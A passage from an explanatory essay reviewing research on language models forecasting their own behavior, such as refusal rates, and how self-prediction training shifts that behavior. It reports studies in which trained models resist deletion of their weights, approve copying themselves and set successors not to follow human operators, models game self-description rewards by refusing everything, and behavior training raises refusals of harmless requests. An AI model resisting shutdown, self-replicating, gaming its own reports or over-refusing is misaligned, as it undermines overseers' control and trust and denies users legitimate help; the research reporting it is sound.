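Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering "yes" to the second question after "Yes" and a 40% chance after "No". The log-odds are +0.41 and −0.41, so the coupling κ, which is the difference between them, is about 0.81. When a model is already confident, a change that looks tiny in probability can be large in log-odds. A coupling of 0.7 could mean a rise from 50% to 67% or from 98% to 99%.

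In 21 of the models, changing the first answer changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other model, Qwen3 0.6B, the average change was 71 points. The conversations contained no instruction to be consistent.

A first "Yes" could make a second "yes" more or less likely. The share of question pairs with a positive coupling, where it became more likely, ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the model. Some negative couplings are reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't be the whole explanation. On the same questions, one version of Qwen3 4B had positive couplings for 12% of pairs when its system prompt told it to answer as a survey respondent, and for 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant.

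Armstrong also looked for the effect inside the models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in every layer of its network. Subtracting the list for "No" from the list for "Yes" gives a geometric direction that represents which answer the model gave. The coupling between two questions tended to be more positive when their directions matched more closely. Within each model, the directions also shared a large component. Removing it eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model, while removing a random direction usually made little difference.

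Besides a record of the earlier answer, the shared direction seems to carry part of some models' general tendency to say yes or no. Even in a more careful version of the procedure, removing it reversed 40% of Qwen3 1.7B's answers to questions asked on their own.

Training models to follow instructions changed how they responded to this direction. Armstrong pushed the internal state toward "Yes" by a fixed amount and recorded which way the second answer moved. In three models that had only learned to predict text, it moved toward "no" on 0% to 21% of questions. After the same models were trained to follow instructions, it moved toward "no" on 14% to 49%. If visible forecasts work in a similar way, an update to an assistant could make it act against its forecasts on some requests where it used to follow them, even if the developers never trained it on forecasts.

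These experiments concern judgments, not forecasts of acts, but a test of self-forecasts would need a similar design. Forcing "Yes" or "No" is like comparing f(1) with f(0). The mild conformist, which acts 70% of the time after a forecast of 1 and 20% of the time after a forecast of 0, would have a coupling of 2.2, and a contrarian would have a negative one. If forecasts moved acts by about as much as these answers moved judgments, f would typically change by 6 to 22 points across its whole range. If that change were spread evenly, the slope would be at most about 0.2, weak enough to leave only one self-consistent forecast. However, we can't tell from two endpoints whether the change is spread evenly or happens suddenly at 0.5. The models were also fairly small by current standards, and they answered without reasoning first.

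### When the model has already chosen

Many current models reason at length before they act, so a forecast could come before, during or after the reasoning. A forecast made after the model has decided what to do is closer to a report of that decision than to a prediction.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured when a model settles on an action. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four directions immediately. The commitment point is the earliest point after which the preferred direction no longer changed.

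The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that, the model changed its preference an average of six times. In the first tenth of the reasoning, it gave an average probability of 35% to the move it would eventually make, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. In the final quarter, it gave that move 92%. When the model explicitly stated its choice in the reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled first, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

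Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found a shorter delay in a small model that answered simple arithmetic questions in a fixed format. The model's preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its answer, which appeared after about 37 to 54 tokens. The preference matched the answer even when the answer was wrong.

Suppose the company's assistant reasons for 1,000 words about a borderline request and decides by word 500 to refuse it. A forecast at word 900 may be very accurate, but it wouldn't show that the assistant could have predicted its choice before thinking about the request. It would also be less useful to a company that wanted to send difficult requests to a reviewer before spending time on them.

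A late forecast can still affect what the model does. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct, then made the model choose immediately.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

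Even when the model was almost certain of its move, a single sentence in its own reasoning claiming that another move was correct could usually change its preference. A neutral sentence did so only 9.6% of the time. The commitment point is therefore when a preference settles if nobody interferes, and the preference can still change afterward. The test probably exaggerates how easily a model would change course in practice, because the model had no chance to continue reasoning and reject the suggestion. A claim that a move is correct is also a stronger reason to choose it than a forecast that the model will choose it.

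### Measuring the response function directly

An experimenter could combine these methods to measure f(p) for refusals.

1. Choose requests that the assistant sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Run each one many times without a forecast to find its sealed refusal rate.
2. Begin a new conversation by showing the assistant the request and asking for the probability that it will refuse.
3. Write the assistant's reply for it, using a number from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Everything else in the conversation stays the same.
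4. Let the assistant handle the request, and record whether it refuses.
5. Repeat this many times for each number, and plot the refusal rate against the forecast.

A standard language model computes its next word from the text so far, so an inserted forecast of "70%" has the same effect as one the model generated after exactly the same text. The concern that an inserted forecast isn't really the assistant's own is more serious for numbers the model would almost never give. It also applies if the model reasons before forecasting, because an inserted number could then contradict the reasoning. Putting the forecast before any reasoning avoids that conflict.

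The sealed runs separate the effect of the number from the effect of being asked. Suppose the experiment gives these results for one request.

| Before handling the request | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No question or forecast | 40% |
| Question, with a forecast of 10% | 44% |
| Question, with a forecast of 40% | 50% |
| Question, with a forecast of 90% | 60% |

Raising the forecast by 80 points raises refusals by 16 points, so the slope of f is 0.2. But showing the assistant its correct sealed forecast of 40% raises the refusal rate to 50%. A pull toward the stated number can't explain this rise, because the number already matches the sealed rate. The question itself is a more likely cause, perhaps because it makes the request seem suspicious. On the line with slope 0.2 through this point, the self-consistent forecast is 52.5%. This example violates the drift model's assumption that a correct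 sealed forecast stays correct when the agent sees it.

Further comparisons could show why the number changes the refusal rate. The experimenter could present the same forecast as another model's prediction, or insert a percentage about an unrelated subject. If the refusal rate changed just as much, the assistant would be responding to a number in its context rather than specifically matching its own prediction. The cause doesn't affect calibration, which depends only on f, but knowing it would help developers who wanted to reduce the effect.

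Most developers could afford the experiment. With 400 runs at each of the 11 forecasts, or 4,400 per request, the standard error of each refusal rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the average slope would be about 0.02, small enough to detect a slope of 0.1. Finding a sudden jump would require more closely spaced forecasts around where it seemed to occur.

The company should also plot the results separately for each request. Armstrong found that the same model could respond positively on some question pairs and negatively on others. If half the requests had a slope of +0.3 and half −0.3, the average curve would be flat, and the company would wrongly conclude that visible forecasts had no effect.

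There is no known published experiment that inserts a range of probability forecasts into a model's context and measures how the model then acts, although one may exist. Okcu and colleagues came closest, but the sentences they inserted named a correct move and did not state a probability. The same method could test whether forecasts affected decisions about the programming contracts in the previous section, where models stated their chance of success immediately before accepting or declining. An experimenter could replace a model's forecast of 80% with 30% and see whether it then declined the contract.

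## Training a model to predict itself also changes it

Developers might try to fix a model's poor self-forecasts by fine-tuning it to predict its own observed behavior. But the same weights produce both the forecasts and the actions, so this training can also change how the model behaves. The new version may then forecast the old version's behavior instead of its own.

### Chasing a moving record

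Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem and write the training as an operator, G:

G(M) = fine-tune(M₀, behavior(M))

M₀ is the model before any self-prediction training, and G(M) is the model that developers get by training M₀ on a record of M's behavior. The first round uses M₀'s own record and produces G(M₀). For another round, the developers would record how G(M₀) behaves, go back to M₀, and train it on the new record. A fixed point is a model M for which G(M) = M, meaning that training M₀ on M's record produces M again. Forecasts that match the record then also match the behavior of the model that makes them.

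Suppose the company's assistant refuses 40% of one type of borderline chemistry request. The company trains it to forecast 40%, and it then refuses 50%. If the rate would have moved to 50% whatever number the company taught, one more round of training, with 50% as the forecast, makes the forecast accurate. But the new rate may depend on the number taught. If teaching the assistant to forecast x makes it refuse a fraction 0.3 + 0.5x of these requests, successive rounds produce refusal rates of 50%, 55% and 57.5%, approaching a fixed point at 60%. As with visible forecasts, repeated rounds converge only if the behavior responds weakly enough to the forecast.

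Reaching a fixed point doesn't guarantee good forecasts. If fine-tuning had no effect, M₀ would be a fixed point and would forecast as badly as before.

### One round of training

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round on four models, using 151 categories of yes/no questions from Anthropic. For each category, they measured how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". A model that endorses a behavior 80% of the time when that means "yes" and 50% when it means "no" has a gap of 30 percentage points. These gaps barely correlate across models, so a model can't predict its own gaps well from general knowledge of AI.

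Blandfort and Pawar trained each model to predict, from several questions of one kind, how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate. They then measured the behavior again and tested the forecasts on 40 categories left out of the training. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured gaps, and the average drift in the gaps.

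| Model | Untrained forecasts, untrained behavior | Trained forecasts, new behavior | Trained forecasts, old behavior | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behavior hardly changed, so their forecasts fit the old and new behavior about equally well, and Gemma came close to a fixed point in one round.

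Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which drifted most, partly describes the model it used to be. Its scores don't support this very well, since its forecasts fit its new behavior much better than its old behavior. Qwen is a better example, because its forecasts fit its old behavior better. More drift went with a larger difference between the old-behavior and new-behavior scores, but which score was higher varied.

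These correlations don't show whether the forecasts are calibrated. If all of Llama's gaps had shrunk by 27 points, forecasts copied from the old record would still correlate perfectly with the new behavior, but each would be 27 points too high. A company that wanted calibrated forecasts would have to compare the forecast values with the new behavior.

### More accurate or just more typical

A model can also become easier to predict without learning anything about itself. If training makes its behavior more like that of other models, a description of a typical AI model will fit it better. Blandfort and Pawar checked for this on a test of demographic bias. They measured how much training improved the correlation between each model's self-reports and its behavior, then subtracted the improvement for a predictor that used only other models' average behavior.

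| Model | Change for self-reports | Change for other models' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.41 | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

More than half of Llama's apparent improvement came from its behavior becoming more typical. DeepSeek's self-reports hardly improved, and most of its positive difference came from its behavior becoming less typical.

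The gains were also narrow. Gemma's self-reports about sycophancy got worse (the correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34), and its average correlation over four evaluations rose only from +0.03 to +0.07. Blandfort and Pawar also tried teaching models to state only how their answers differed from a typical model's. On the bias test, this raised Gemma's difference to +0.40 but lowered DeepSeek's to −0.04.

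Training models to predict their responses to single prompts had a similarly limited effect. Following the method of Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 examples to predict properties of their next response, such as its second word. The models became much better at this but barely better at describing their general tendencies.

| Model | Single-prompt accuracy before | After | Self-report correlation before | After |
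|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 74% | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% | 70% | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 65% | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 71% | +0.02 | +0.04 |

This fits Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that no single computation contains an overall rate, so training can teach a rate only as a memorized fact about one family of questions. They propose a test that compares asking about each case separately and averaging the answers with showing the model all the cases at once and asking for the rate. If models have trouble combining many cases into a rate, the first method should work better. If it does, a company could estimate its assistant's refusal rate by collecting a forecast for each request and averaging the forecasts itself.

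### Limiting the drift

Developers can add a training penalty that discourages the model from departing from its original behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that this can also help a model's self-explanations match any changes in behavior that still occur. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed a cue from the prompt. In one task the cue was a hint about the answer to an exam question, and in another it was a description of the user's role, which could affect whether the model refused.

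All the training labels came from the model's behavior before training, so some became wrong as the behavior drifted. On test cases where the old and new behavior implied different explanations, the trained model gave the one that fit its new behavior 79% of the time for exam hints and 63% of the time for refusals. Without the penalty, the behavior drifted further, and the explanations fit the old behavior better than the new.

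The explanations and the behavior seem to share much of their computation. When Guo and colleagues copied internal activations from one prompt to another, the effects on the model's answer and on its explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

Guo and colleagues tested how accurate the labels need to be by regenerating them throughout training and deliberately making some wrong. The explanations tracked the model's current behavior when at least 70% of the labels were right, but their accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. This threshold can't be general, because labels from a Llama model also worked, though they agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. The explanations were less accurate with Llama's labels, matching Qwen's behavior 69% of the time instead of 88%. Random errors may do more harm than labels that consistently reflect another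 model's behavior.

When Guo and colleagues also added empathetic conversations of a kind known to increase sycophancy to the training data, the explanations shifted along with the behavior, without new labels. This could help companies that update their assistants often. However, each model learned to explain only one kind of cue, and its explanations were statements about whether an answer would change, not probabilities.

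Another option is to leave the acting model's weights unchanged. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make a frozen model describe a habit it had picked up in earlier fine-tuning. The adapter revealed the hidden behavior in all seven test cases, though it sometimes reported behaviors the model didn't have. If a company used such an adapter only when asking for forecasts, training it couldn't change how the company's assistant handled requests. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter produced descriptions, so the company would have to train a different one to state probabilities.

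### Learning by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning can teach a wider range of self-predictions. Zeng and colleagues used it to train models on questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, how likely they were to answer correctly, and how often a feature would appear in their output. For questions about rates, the reward depended on the squared error. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that it would use certain built-in functions in a program, but it used them in one of five attempts. Its score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48.

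Training on a mixture of these questions improved the average scores of Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models. Training on one type of question often improved performance on others. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't transfer reliably to new types of question.

Zeng and colleagues recorded nearly all the correct answers before training began. In a comparison run, they updated the answers as the model changed, but this made no significant difference, probably because the training left most of the model's behavior intact. With a fixed record, the model can't earn a higher reward by making its behavior easier to predict, since the reward depends on behavior that has already happened.

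Karvonen and colleagues trained models on more natural examples. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behavior in a model's conversations and tested which edits to the prompt changed that behavior. The model then learned to predict the results. An edit counted as changing the behavior if the behavior's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the frequency shifted by at most 15.

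Two Qwen models improved substantially on new conversations, including ones from a different source. They also improved at saying whether a planted hint had changed their answer, which the training had not targeted. On the new conversations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcript without having had that training.

Neither group found consistent evidence that a model had privileged access to its own behavior. In some of Zeng and colleagues' tests, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama did. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's experiments predicted that model as well as it predicted itself. A company could therefore train a separate model to forecast its assistant's behavior, and the assistant would not drift because its weights would stay the same.

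### Self-descriptions that change choices

Training on self-descriptions can change behavior that the descriptions never mention. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models on different answers to what a model means by "I": its weights, the process currently running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues. Hao and Ho filtered out preferences, intentions and value judgments, so a dialogue could include the claim that the model was its weights but not that it wanted to keep them.

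The models then had to approve or reject proposals to end one of these things permanently. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected deleting them 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did. For models that had learned to identify with one of the other things, the increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for goals. In most cases, the trained models were more willing than untrained ones to accept changes to things they had not learned to identify with, so they had not simply become more resistant to change.

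Untrained models approved making a copy of themselves 15% of the time, although the copy would serve no purpose. Models trained to have an identity that could exist in several places at once approved it 42% to 53% of the time. In another test, models chose how to configure a more capable successor. Untrained models had it follow the human operator 96% of the time, while models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose this 41% to 46% of the time.

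All these results are multiple-choice answers about hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The models might act differently if they had real control over a successor.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) studied models trained to react, in conversations with a counselor, like people who held certain beliefs about themselves. The training also affected ordinary tasks. Compared with models trained to express the belief that they were worthy, those trained to express the belief that they were worthless were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong, and less likely to state a need of their own. The trained beliefs persisted, in weaker form, when the models returned to their usual role as assistants.

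Self-forecasts are usually much narrower than these descriptions, so their side effects may be smaller. Still, a company that trains its assistant to forecast refusals should re-test other behaviors as well as refusals, because those could also have changed.

### Rewarding agreement

In the methods described so far, developers treat drift as an unwanted side effect. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a model when its statements about itself match its behavior. The model produces the two in separate conversations, and a setting, λ, controls how much training changes each. At λ = 0, training updates only the statements, at λ = 1 it updates only the behavior, and at values in between it updates both.

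Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the model saw sequences of flips but never the probability. It learned to imitate these coins but couldn't state their probabilities accurately. Pres and colleagues then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fit the flips it produced, without rewarding changes to the flips. On ten coins left out of this stage, the agreement between stated and actual frequencies, measured by R², rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. This is close to direct training in calibration. If the reward had applied to the flips too, the model could have scored better by making every coin always land heads and stating a 100% probability of heads.

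In the other main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote rules of two or three sentences describing how it would treat a category of sensitive request, and a panel of AI judges scored whether its responses followed them. To test whether the rules were informative, Pres and colleagues asked a Gemini model to predict refusals with and without reading the rules. The table gives the share of Gemini's errors that the rules eliminated. Negative values mean the rules made its predictions worse.

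| Training | Gemini's errors eliminated | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9% | 15% | 1% to 3% |
| Statements only (λ = 0) | 81% | Slightly fewer than 15% | 3% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 66% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behavior only (λ = 1) | −29% | 0.5% | 10% |

Updating the behavior made the model much safer, but the model refused more harmless requests and its rules became even less useful to Gemini. Many of the original rules were vague, so the judges could find a response consistent with a rule that Gemini interpreted differently. Updating the statements made the rules far more specific. When Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse under its own rules, the model refused 36% of them before this training and 92% afterward.

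A model can also make its self-description match its behavior in useless ways, such as by saying that it refuses everything and then refusing everything. Without safeguards, models often ended up claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is consistent with almost any behavior. Pres and colleagues therefore required the rules to say what the model would and wouldn't do, used judges with conflicting ethical views, and penalized unnecessary refusals when training the behavior. The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses. The method had trouble with Qwen3-8B because the model complied so readily that its responses couldn't show whether its rules about refusing were accurate.

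### Which side should move

Before this training, Llama predicted that it would not respond to requests that invoked discriminatory stereotypes, but it then complied when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Developers could make the model's predictions match its behavior by training it either to refuse such requests or to predict that it will answer them.

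When an assistant's behavior doesn't match what it says about itself, the company should change whichever is wrong. If the assistant says it refuses questions about nerve agents but answers them, the company should change the behavior. If it says it refuses questions about school chemistry but helps the student, the company should change the statement. Rewarding agreement between the two doesn't favor the right correction, just as measuring calibration doesn't show which self-consistent forecast is better.

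Part of the difficulty is that "I would refuse" can be either a forecast or a commitment. The company could ask separately whether the assistant will refuse a request and whether it should. The forecast should always match the behavior, even when the behavior is bad, because an accurate warning lets the company send the request to a human reviewer. The behavior should match what the assistant ought to do, which someone has to judge independently of the forecast.

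Teaching a model to admit a bad habit might conceivably reinforce it, given how much self-descriptions can affect behavior. Pres and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, since harmful requests succeeded slightly less often after the researchers updated only the model's statements about itself. It would make sense for the company to correct the behavior before training the forecasts and then test both again, because correcting it afterward could make the new forecasts out of date.

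The behavior can be judged against developers' published specifications. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "north star" for how its models should behave, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it. These tests measure something different from calibration, because a model that correctly forecasts that it will break a rule 20% of the time is well calibrated but still breaks the rule.

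Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. In a separate explanation of the document, Anthropic acknowledges that rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but warns that models can apply them badly in unanticipated situations, so it reserves absolute rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviors. A model that reliably follows such a rule can easily predict what it will do, while one that weighs each case may be unable to predict its decision until it has reasoned through the case. Strongly rewarding predictable behavior would therefore favor rigid rules even where Anthropic wants judgment.

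Hao and Ho point out that neither company's document settles what a model's "I" refers to. Self-forecasts have the same ambiguity, because the "you" in "How often will you refuse?" could mean the version whose behavior the developers recorded or the version produced by training. Users will interact with the trained version, so developers should test its forecasts against its own behavior.
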